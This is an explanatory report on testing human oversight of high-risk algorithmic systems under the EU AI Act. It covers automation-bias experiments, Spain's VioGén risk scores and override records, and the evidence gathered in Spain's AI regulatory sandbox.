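The participants' expertise may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Some studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. An online experiment may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained recruiter would defer to a system.

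But even professionals who resist most of the advice can pass on some of its bias, as those in the JRC's experiment did. The largest improvement there came from removing gender from the model, which suggests that providers should correct the system first and treat oversight as a backup.

### How to measure automation bias

The benefits agency in the previous section planted 200 wrong recommendations, and its caseworkers missed 30% of them. That shows how well oversight worked, but not how much the system was to blame, because the caseworkers might have got some of those files wrong without any advice. To separate the two, the tester needs a group that decides without advice:

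automation bias effect = error rate under wrong advice − error rate without advice

Suppose a bank prepares loan files for which its lending rules give a clear answer. It assigns loan officers at random to see each file with correct advice, with wrong advice or with none. Nobody sees the same file twice. The results are invented:

| | Decisions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 300 | 54 | 18% |
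| Correct advice | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| Wrong advice | 300 | 126 | 42% |

The effect is 42 − 18 = 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the decisions are independent. Without the first row, the bank might have blamed the system for all 42%.

The middle row matters because advice can reduce officers' errors overall while increasing them for one group. If the system is wrong about 10% of applicants, the officers' error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 42% = 11.4%, compared with 18% when they work alone. But if it is wrong about 35% of applicants with foreign income, the officers' error rate for that group is 0.65 × 8% + 0.35 × 42% = 19.9%, above the 18% they have without it. A provider should therefore report the result by group.

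A test for discrimination often has no single correct answer, as with the four equal CVs, so the tester can compare selection rates instead of errors. In the University of Washington experiment, a system severely biased towards White candidates raised the share of rounds in which participants favoured those candidates from 49% to 90%.

Both versions measure whether people follow a bad recommendation, but not whether they overlook a problem that the system fails to flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with the US Military Academy and the general public, acknowledges this limit in its design. To test this, a provider can leave a strong candidate off the shortlist and see whether the recruiter finds the missing CV.

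### How many planted errors are enough

The number depends on the smallest effect that matters. Write p₁ for the error rate without advice and p₂ for the rate under wrong advice. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each of these two groups needs approximately:

decisions per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If officers working alone make errors in 18% of decisions, detecting an increase of 24 percentage points in that rate takes only 53 decisions per group. Detecting an increase of 10 points takes about 270 per group, and detecting an increase of 5 points takes about 1,000.

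These figures assume that decisions are independent, but a careless officer will make mistakes on several files. To correct for this, the tester multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of test decisions per officer and ρ is how alike one officer's decisions are, from 0 to 1. With 10 decisions per officer and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Detecting a 10-point increase then takes about 520 decisions, or 52 officers, in each group. Testing the same officers with and without advice, on different files, usually takes fewer officers.

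Many officers can judge the same planted file, so the tester doesn't need 520 different files. But a test with five files would show only how officers respond to those five mistakes. A test with thirty or more files, covering the kinds of mistakes the system actually makes, would be much more convincing.

### Keeping reviewers from spotting the test

If a third of the advice is wrong, as in a short laboratory test, reviewers will soon stop trusting the system, and the test will underestimate their bias towards accepting its advice. If the real system is wrong 5% of the time, a test with 10 planted errors should spread them over about 200 files, which may take several weeks.

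Wilson and colleagues hid their purpose with the cover story and with the unqualified candidate, whose race differed from the two they were comparing. Choosing him also showed that a participant wasn't paying attention, and they excluded those rounds. An employer can take similar precautions:

- give planted files the same format, numbering and arrival times as real ones;
- tell staff that tests will take place, but not when;
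- ask them afterwards whether they recognised any test files, and report the results with and without those who did;
- keep fictitious applicants from taking a real person's place on a shortlist, for example by running the test on a copy of the system.

An open test like the JRC's is still useful as a best case. If overseers fail to correct a bias that someone has just explained to them, they are unlikely to correct one they have to discover for themselves.

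### Which remedies help

In half of the University of Washington experiment, participants took an implicit association test before they read the CVs. This test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers often use it in bias training. Taking the test beforehand appeared to raise the selection of candidates who defied the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so the evidence for this inexpensive measure is weak. The JRC's warning was closer to what a provider might put in a manual, and people who received it followed the generic models as often as others followed the fair ones.

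The JRC's professionals could see the grades for gender and nationality in the explanations, but the generic models still influenced them. Every group received explanations, so we can't tell whether the influence would have been stronger without them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for parole decisions, with explanations specifically about fairness. The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether there is one. A provider should test its own explanations by counting wrong decisions instead of how often people agree with the system, because people can agree with good advice without being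 biased.

People who decide before seeing an AI's advice still sometimes switch to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image and then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times (7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice 29 times. Time pressure did not change how often they followed wrong advice, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, people also decided first, and they switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

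These rates look low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The share of correct judgements that experts abandoned when the advice was wrong must be higher. A provider should also test a group that sees the advice immediately, to find out whether deciding before seeing it helps.

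Showing reviewers a confidence score can help only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. The provider can check this before involving any reviewers. As a hypothetical example, if the system made 40 of its 50 known mistakes with high confidence, the score would reassure reviewers in 80% of the cases they most need to question.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If rejecting a recommendation requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, the provider has given overseers a reason to accept. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would be fairer, although it would slow the work.

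### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

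Both experiments support the premise that a person who makes the final decision may not remove a system's bias, but they don't show that oversight always fails. The Parliament Magazine article gives counterexamples, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people involved, because people are flexible and can be held accountable. *Better together*, an article on oversight in the AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. On that view, a loan officer who can listen to a rejected applicant has some value even if the error rate stays the same.

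The Act partly addresses Green's argument. It requires human oversight in addition to its requirements for data, accuracy and robustness, so a provider can't lawfully use oversight to excuse a biased model. But the Act does not require public approval, and it does not expressly require an experiment on the people who will oversee the system. In a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm. This keeps the most useful part of Green's proposal without requiring public approval of each system.

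Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14(4) for requiring only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. They also argue that the Act should not place this duty on the provider alone. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which can also cause automation bias.

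Proving a violation would be difficult because one wrong decision rarely shows that a reviewer relied too much on the system, and re-enacting the situation would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as decisions made suspiciously fast.

They offer a partial reply in their own reading of the Act. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that a provider must take measures that work. They also think deployers plausibly share this duty under Article 26. This interpretation is reasonable, but courts don't have to accept it. They suggest that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research, and that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", though they doubt legislators would want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The testing clause in the draft standard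 on human oversight may partly achieve this.

A provider that worries only about automation bias could overcorrect and teach reviewers to distrust good advice. The professionals in the JRC's experiment overrode the fair models partly to suit their own preferences. A test should therefore count both the correct recommendations that reviewers reject and the wrong ones that they accept.

### What a provider can prove, and what only a deployer can

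Before selling a CV screener, a provider can run a controlled experiment on people like its future users to measure how much wrong advice raises their error rate, whether one interface works better than another, and how much time reviewers need. The results hold for the kinds of mistake and the workload tested. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, as saying she does not want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI. The provider is usually the only party that can change the model, so it should have to run this test.

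The provider cannot prove that a particular employer's recruiters will behave the same way. They may have 200 CVs to read in a morning, or a manager who questions every override. The JRC interviews suggest that people follow their employer's priorities, which a provider cannot reproduce in a laboratory. Only the deployer can plant errors in its staff's normal work, compare results across shifts and workloads, and check whom it hires. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which also requires the deployer's records.

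Many deployers are too small to run this test alone. If eight recruiters each judged 10 files with planted errors in the advice and 10 comparable files without advice, an employer could reliably detect only effects of about 20 percentage points or more. The provider could supply the same test files to many customers and pool their results, as long as it also reports any large differences between customers.

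An auditor will need the usual thresholds and decision records, the planted files with their correct answers, a record of who saw which version, and the reason for each exclusion. Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,526 of 2,300 rounds. They removed rounds in which people chose the unqualified candidate and others affected by an error in the recommendations, and they explained both exclusions. A provider that drops a third of its data without explaining why has not shown that its oversight works.

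The results could also help show whether a loan officer's review is more than token, which matters under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a lender's final decision depended decisively on an automated score, even though a person formally made the decision.

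## Spain's VioGén system: what records of human overrides show

An agency that has never tested its staff with planted errors may still know how often they change a system's output. Spanish police use VioGén to score the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. According to a widely quoted figure, officers left 95% of its scores unchanged. A rate that high could mean that nobody oversees the system, but good oversight could also produce it.

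Police have used VioGén since July 2007. A woman's risk level determines how much protection she receives, from regular contact with officers to a permanent guard. On 30 September 2026 the system had 106,972 active cases, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026).

### How the software calculates the score

An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man, the woman and any children. The version described in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, has 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon. The software adds up the weights of those that are present:

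score = sum over all indicators of (weight × 1 if present, 0 if absent)

It then compares the score with fixed thresholds. In an earlier version of the form, a score above 21.886 meant medium risk, above 34.715 high risk and above 45.284 extreme risk.

The developers of that version used data on 3,907 women from autumn 2015 and followed them until the end of April 2016. They built the model on 60% of the sample and validated it on the rest. They set the lowest threshold to miss few women in danger. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them, so whether a woman is rated "medium risk" depends partly on how many officers there are.

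Officers later reassess each case with a second form. The interior ministry's current rules, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), set deadlines ranging from 72 hours at extreme risk to 90 days at low risk without court measures.

A new version, VioGén-2, has run since October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). New rules took effect in mid-2025, after the criticism described in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). They abolished the "no appreciable risk" level, partly because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low".

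### What officers may change

Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it. The ministry's rules still describe the officer as making the final decision, "in agreement or disagreement" with the system.

This restriction prevents an officer who doesn't take a woman seriously from removing her protection. But it may lead officers to spend time on women who need less protection while others wait. It may also conflict with Article 14(4), under which overseers must be able to disregard or override an output in any particular case. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" in that article probably allow the restriction.

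Officers can also change the risk level indirectly, because they may fill in the first form several times within 72 hours. This lets them add information they did not have at first, but only the last version goes to the court. If a woman scores 20.9 on the older scale, adding one indicator with a weight of 2 moves her from low to medium risk, and removing it later moves her back. A count of overrides would miss both changes, so the system should keep every version of the form, with the time and author of each change.

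### What the audit and other studies found

The 95% figure in the Eticas audit comes from a 2014 source, so it predates both the 2019 form and VioGén-2. The percentage alone can't show that officers are delegating their judgement to the system, as Eticas concludes, because they may have agreed with most of the scores after careful thought. Some officers probably are delegating their judgement, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also describes officers who rely on the system blindly.

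The interior ministry never took up Eticas' offer of a free, confidential internal audit. Without access to the system's data, Eticas used interviews and the court records of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed described problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their score. Eticas worked with a foundation that supports survivors, so these women may not be typical. Under the new rules, police must tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it.

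Official studies are more favourable. *Policía predictiva*, by Martínez, García and colleagues, cites 2019 research suggesting that using VioGén reduces repeat violence. But people who helped develop the system carried out most of the published studies, and outsiders lack the data to check them.

In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia report based on research that mostly ended in 2022, Martínez Garay (2025) considers the ministry's claim of less repeat violence consistent with the available data. The great majority of women rated low-risk suffered no further recorded attack, but this is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate if few women at any risk level were attacked again. Many women rated high-risk were not attacked again either, partly because police protected them.

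The report also found signs that the system protects women born outside Spain less well. The data were too limited for a firm conclusion, but they are a good reason for the ministry to publish accuracy and override rates by country of birth.

*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of the algorithms in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases were rated high or extreme risk. The share was already low in 2021, at 0.85%, according to the Eticas audit. A small share does not prove that the system underestimates risk, since the thresholds partly reflect police resources. The region would have a stronger case if it showed that many women rated at the lower levels were later attacked.

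### Two systems with even fewer overrides

RisCanvi estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend or behave dangerously in other ways. Prison staff use it when deciding how strict a prisoner's regime should be. In 2021 the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that staff departed from the algorithm in about 3% of cases.

Martínez Garay found that RisCanvi was fairly good at identifying prisoners with a low risk of violent reoffending but much worse at identifying those with a high risk. A low override rate is therefore more worrying for prisoners rated high-risk, who may stay under a strict regime because they were wrongly rated. A single rate for all prisoners doesn't show how often staff override high-risk ratings in particular. Outsiders can investigate this because the Catalan government publishes anonymised data.

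From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100.

These rates do not show that Spanish police were more critical than the overseers of the other two systems. Spanish officers can change a score in only one direction, and nobody knows how many scores in each system were wrong.

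### Why the rate proves little

Suppose a system sorts 1,000 people into high and low risk and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers may change the result in either direction, and they change 50. All the numbers are invented:

| | Careful reviewers | Reviewers who choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong scores corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right scores spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Errors after review | 60 | 140 |

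The number of errors after review is:

errors after review = original errors − errors corrected + right scores spoiled

The careful reviewers reduce the number of errors by 40%, while the others increase it by 40%. An auditor therefore also needs to measure the share of overrides that were right (90% for the careful reviewers and 10% for the others) and the share of wrong scores that reviewers caught (45% and 5%).

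Reviewers who may only raise scores, as in VioGén, cannot correct scores that are too high. If 60 of 100 wrong scores were too low and 40 too high, even reviewers who made no mistakes could correct only 60.

Setting a target rate for overrides would do harm, because staff could meet a target of, say, 10% by changing every tenth score without reading the file. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, because it may mean that the system, the workload or the instructions have changed.

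### What else to record

*The first judgement* shows whether the score changed the officer's mind. Suppose officers write down a level before they see the score, and disagree with the system in 200 of 1,000 cases. If they override 50 scores, they have given up their own view 150 times. Other officers might disagree in only 50 cases and override all 50. Their override rates are the same, but only the first group deferred to the system. (Deferring is not always a mistake, since the system may have been right.)

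As in the benefits agency, using a random 5% of cases would keep the extra work small. Police carried out about 7.1 million assessments between July 2007 and January 2025, or roughly 400,000 a year, so spending an extra minute on 5% of them would take about 340 hours a year.

*The time spent* on a review can show that it was too short for the officer to check the score. An officer who confirms a score four seconds after it appears has probably not compared it with the file. A long interval is weaker evidence that the officer did compare them, because the officer may have been on the phone.

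*The reason* should name the fact that led the officer to raise or keep the level. If many officers raise scores because of threats on social media, the developers may need to add an indicator for them. The ministry now plans to add indicators for digital harassment and economic control, according to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). Officers should also give reasons for a sample of the scores they leave unchanged, so that accepting a score doesn't always take less paperwork than raising it.

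The recorded outcome should include any new attacks, threats and breaches of court orders, with their dates and severity. The record should also state what protection the woman actually received, because raising her risk level does not help her if no officer is available.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts how police in Madrid accepted a low score in 2022 for a woman whose husband killed her seven weeks later. Her case would look the same in an override log as thousands of correct low scores. An inquiry would also need to know what the officer thought before seeing the score, and whether any answer on the form was wrong or missing.

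### Outcomes depend on the protection given

Even a complete record would not directly show which overrides were right. Suppose officers raise the risk level of 100 women, 30 of whom would be attacked without the extra protection, and 10% of the women they leave at low risk are attacked. The officers chose women who were at three times the risk. But if the protection prevents 20 of the 30 attacks, the records show the same 10% rate in both groups, and the officers seem to have chosen no better than chance.

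The records are also incomplete. A woman may not report a new attack, and police can close a low- or medium-risk case without court measures if she repeatedly refuses protection. Many women never enter the system. AIthropology Lab reports that 34 of the 47 women killed by partners or former partners in 2026 up to 23 November had no earlier complaint on record.

*Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) tested a trained model on VioGén data. As Eticas notes in discussing this research, a control group without protection would be unacceptable on legal and ethical grounds. Police cannot leave women unprotected to find out who would be attacked, but they could learn something in other ways:

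- *Read old files again.* Specialists judge a random sample of cases from what police knew at the time, without seeing the score, the officer's decision or the outcome. This gives a benchmark for raised and unchanged scores alike, although the specialists can make mistakes too.
- *Compare women near a threshold.* As with the sepsis alerts, a difference in outcomes between those just below and just above it suggests how much the extra protection helps.
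- *Compare officers.* If chance decides who handles a case, the ministry can check whether women fare better with officers who raise scores more often.

The last comparison needs many cases. Suppose one group of officers raises 10% of scores and another raises 2%, and every 100 raised scores prevent 20 attacks. Among 1,000 women assessed by each group, the first group would prevent 16 more attacks than the second. If 10% of the women the second group assesses are attacked, the ministry would need about 5,000 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

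### Whether the AI Act covers VioGén

According to the Ministerio del Interior, VioGén-2 does not use machine learning, and its thresholds do not change in use. Martínez Garay reads the Act's definition as requiring a system to adapt after deployment, and concludes that VioGén is not an AI system. That reading is hard to accept, since Article 3(1) says only that a system "may" adapt.

Like DUO's risk profile, VioGén is a borderline case under the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its output. VioGén's developers estimated some of its weights from data, which supports counting it as AI. But experts set others, and the finished software only adds up points. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some simple prediction methods.

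If VioGén is an AI system, it closely matches point 6(a) of Annex III, which covers police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that point 5(a), on access to essential public assistance, might also apply.

Because public authorities already use VioGén, it would have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A significant change to its design after 2 December 2027 would end that grace period. Borraz (2026) reported on 3 December, in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, that the ministry is preparing a new risk assessment after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings, but has left its introduction to the next government. The compliance deadline could therefore depend on when the new assessment is introduced.

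### The logs the Act requires

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

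Outside biometric identification, the Act does not list what each log entry must contain, so it does not expressly require a record of the first judgement, the time spent or the reason for a decision. For VioGén, a provider would have a weak argument that logging scores and software errors is enough, because nobody can monitor oversight from a log that leaves out what the overseers did.

Six months is also too short. A low-risk case without court measures may have only two reassessments in that time, and the police could have deleted the log before an attack in the eighth month. The ministry should keep the entries for at least as long as it follows the women, and replace names with codes once officers no longer need the names.

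The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to give providers a more specific way to meet Article 12. Its value for oversight will depend largely on whether it treats a human decision as an event to log. If a provider stores the scores in one file and the officers' decisions in another, both entries for a case should carry the same case number and model version so an auditor can match them.

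## Spain's regulatory sandbox: assembling the evidence an auditor will check

Bias tests, robustness results and override logs help an auditor only if the provider has assembled them in a form an outsider can follow. The AI Act requires the provider to do this in a single file, the technical documentation described in Annex IV, before it sells the system. Some of the first companies to practise preparing this file took part in Spain's AI sandbox, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026.

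A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which companies prepare a product with guidance from public authorities. Spain's was the first for AI in the EU, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The ministry ran it with support from AESIA, the agency that supervises AI in Spain. The companies learned what the Act requires, adapted their systems and went through simulated conformity assessments.

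### Who took part

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) lists the twelve systems:

| Sector | Systems |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena's credit scoring from bank transactions; a system that processes transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia |
| Biometrics | Veridas's age check for vending machines; Herta Security's face recognition for crowds |
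| Employment | Adevinta's ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs; Shakers's matching of freelancers to projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion's monitoring of transport sites; Loradix's cybersecurity for remote electricity metering |
| Machinery | Airbus's assistant for questions about operating instructions, built on Google's Gemini |
| Health products | Bit&Brain's sleep platform; Tucuvi's voice assistant that phones patients; Made of Genes's risk scores for metabolic disease |

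The ministry mostly chose the two best-scoring applications in each sector. Companies with systems for education, migration and justice also applied, but the ministry chose none of them, so the sandbox produced no experience with exam marking or asylum decisions.

Eleven of the twelve systems completed the programme. The closing announcement does not name the other one or describe what participants found hard, which is a pity, because other companies could have learned a lot from that. There are some indirect signs:

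- *Classification.* The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) lists 29 rejected applications. Nine of them failed because the papers did not show that the system was high-risk, including one for an employment tool. Some of the nine may simply not have been high-risk.
- *Basic terms.* The introductory guide by AESIA (2025) is meant partly to clear up participants' most common doubts. Much of it explains terms such as "testing data" and "substantial modification".
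- *Sensitive data.* Participants could not rely on the Act's permission to use special categories of data for bias testing, because it did not apply yet. They would have needed another legal basis, so their tests for ethnic bias were probably limited.

### What the guides ask for

In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides based on the sandbox (*Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published*, 2025). Two are introductions, 13 cover technical requirements, and one explains a set of checklists. The guides are not binding, and the December versions predate the Digital Omnibus, so readers should compare them with the current law, for example in the European Commission's *Article 10*, which marks the amended passages. The guides could still have influence outside Spain, because they will serve as a basis for the Commission working group's own guidelines, according to AESIA's *Resources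 for using AI* (2025).

*Data.* The data guide (AESIA, 2025) treats bias analysis as compulsory for every system. The provider looks for likely sources of bias, measures their effect and decides whether to correct it. The provider should also compare error rates between groups, including groups defined by a combination of traits, such as sex and ethnic origin. A system could count as unbiased if the differences stay within a "sufficiently small delta", but the guide doesn't suggest a number.

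Some of the guide's formulas could mislead an auditor. For example, the guide defines "class labelling accuracy" as the share of samples with the wrong label, so a data set without errors scores 0%. A provider should write the formula next to each result.

*Accuracy.* AESIA wants the provider to choose a metric that fits the intended purpose and the risks, and to keep the test data out of training and tuning. One of its examples is a system that helps police detect false complaints. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of each complaint's text to check that no complaint is in both the training and the test data. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it finds only exact copies, since one added comma changes the fingerprint.

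The developer in the example then chooses the AUC as a metric, although the main risk is that police dismiss a true complaint. As the sepsis case showed, the AUC doesn't measure how often that would happen at a particular threshold.

AESIA describes six steps for testing robustness: set the requirements and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. For the complaints system, the tester changes 5% of the words at random and checks how much the output changes. If the system is not robust enough, the provider goes back to an earlier step and repeats the process until it is. Repeating the process is sensible if the provider improves the model, but the guide also allows it to rethink the experiments or correct the analysis, so a provider could look for a test that its system passes.

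*Cybersecurity.* The cybersecurity guide covers measures against attacks throughout the system's life, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The robustness guide refers to it for the rule that the provider should validate the system in the same software environment in which it will run. The data guide warns that attackers could poison training data if the provider pays anonymous online workers to label it.

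AESIA (2025) recommends testing human oversight with a "forced error" mode, which makes the system give wrong outputs to check whether overseers notice. Providers should enable it only in a test environment. This protects real people but makes it easier for staff to recognise the test.

The agency also prefers that a person approve each action beforehand rather than review it afterwards. This suits its example of an authority that grants benefits, but is less convincing for its other example, an insulin pump, which the introductory guide describes as delivering insulin automatically. A patient may need the next dose before a doctor can approve it.

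The oversight guide ends with a list of 32 documents to keep. They cover requirements, manuals and procedures, but none records a test result, so a provider could hand over all 32 without showing that an overseer had ever caught an error.

The checklists have a similar limit, because a company can tick every box even if its tests are weak. AESIA provides one for each of 12 requirements, and companies use them to identify gaps and plan changes. They are a good way to find missing documents.

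### Where the evidence goes

Annex IV requires more than the oversight guide lists. Under point 2(g), the file must include the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The data guide suggests that points 2(d) and 3 alone might be enough for data governance, but a provider that followed this advice could leave out the bias test itself.

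The instructions for use give deployers a shorter version. The table shows where the main evidence belongs, using the methods from the earlier cases:

| Requirement | Test | Record | Place in Annex IV and the instructions | An auditor's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data bias | Count files and missing values by group; relabel a sample | Datasheet with counts and agreement by group | 2(d) | Which groups have too few files, and what did you do about it? |
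| Output bias | Compare error rates by group, or run paired tests | Raw counts by group; reason for the chosen measure | 2(g) and 3; instructions: performance by group | What do the measures you did not choose show? |
| Accuracy | Test on later data from new sites | Confusion matrix, threshold, base rate, definition of the outcome | 2(g), 3 and 4; instructions: accuracy level and metric | What precision should this customer expect? |
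| Robustness | Hold out whole sites; add faults of increasing strength | Result at each strength; the cases that failed | 2(g); instructions: conditions that affect performance | How do you know that faults in use are no stronger? |
| Cybersecurity | Plant poisoned data; search for the worst case | Each attack, its strength and what the attacker knew | 2(h); instructions: level tested | Which attacks did you leave out, and why? |
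| Oversight | Plant errors; test the override and stop functions | Errors caught and missed, with a comparison group | 2(e) and 3; instructions: oversight measures | How many wrong outputs do staff catch on a busy day? |

Most harmonised standards are still missing, and under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has not applied them must also describe in detail how it met the requirements.

### What makes a record checkable

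The provider can make it possible for an auditor to check a test result instead of having to trust the report.

The acceptance limit should have a date earlier than the test and a reason for the number. A date typed into a document proves little, because anyone can change it later. For stronger evidence, the provider can send the limit to a customer before the test or have a timestamping service sign it then.

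The report also has to identify the exact data and model. Version control keeps every earlier version of a file, and a fingerprint shows whether the auditor has the same version. appliedAI Institute's *Data and Data Governance* links data versioning to Article 10's requirements on the data's origin and suitability. If the provider rents its model from a supplier, it should also store the raw outputs, because the supplier may withdraw the version that was used.

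A script should then turn the stored data and model into the reported figures without manual steps. Amsterdam's staff could not recreate their original data split, and a script that saved it would have prevented this. An auditor can also use the script to change one setting, such as the threshold, and see whether the system passes only at the reported value. If the model's answers vary at random, the report should state how much variation is normal.

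The provider should keep the reports of failed tests, because a pass means less after many attempts. An inadequate model with a 10% chance of passing a test by luck has a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. An auditor who saw only the last report would have no reason to doubt the pass. Annex IV refers to "all test reports", which is a good argument that the law requires the failed ones too.

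Finally, Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The file should name the person who made that judgment. That person should have the authority to stop the release and should not be the model's developer.

Bias tests that use special categories of data are harder to repeat, because Article 4a requires the provider to delete those data once it has corrected the bias. An auditor who arrives later can rerun the script, but not with the deleted data, such as people's ethnic origin. The provider should therefore keep the confusion matrix for each group, which contains no personal data if the groups are large enough. It could also ask an independent colleague to rerun the test before the deletion and sign the result.

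### A sample entry

This invented entry concerns a CV ranker and its treatment of qualified women and men:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | B-07: share of qualified applicants left off the shortlist |
| Limit | The 95% interval for the difference must lie entirely within 5 points of zero. Set on 1 March 2027 |
| Reason | With 200 qualified women a year, a customer would miss at most 10 more than at the men's rate |
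| Data | Test set T-12, fingerprint 9f3c…; no CVs from the training data |
| Model | Ranker 2.4, threshold 0.62 |
| Script | bias_test, version 18 |
| Result, 18 May 2027 | Women: 255 of 1,500 (17%). Men: 240 of 1,500 (16%). Difference: 1.0 point (−1.7 to 3.7). Passed |
| Earlier test, 14 April 2027 | Ranker 2.3, test set T-11. Women: 152 of 800 (19%). Men: 128 of 800 (16%). Difference: 3.0 points (−0.7 to 6.7). Failed |
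| Not tested | Ethnic origin; applicants over 60 (only 35 CVs) |
| Remaining risk | Accepted by Marta Ferrer, head of product safety, on 20 May 2027, until the next model version |

The ranker failed in April even though the measured difference was below 5 points, because the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to 6.7 points. An auditor reading the entry would also naturally ask why the company released the ranker without testing it for ethnic bias.

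### Who carries out the conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 sets out several ways to do this.

*Self-assessment under Annex VI* applies to most Annex III uses, such as credit scoring or the ranking of applicants on InfoJobs. The provider checks, without outside involvement, that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that the development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking.

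*Assessment under Annex VII* involves a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition for crowds, may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. Without such standards for Articles 10, 14 and 15, they need a notified body. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the rules) acts as the notified body.

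A notified body can get full access to the training, validation and testing data it needs. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out its own. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

*Products covered by Annex I*, such as medical devices, go through the assessment that their sector's law requires, and the assessor checks the AI requirements at the same time.

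Market surveillance authorities can still audit a self-assessed system after it goes on sale. Under Article 74, they can demand its documentation and data sets. They can also demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient.

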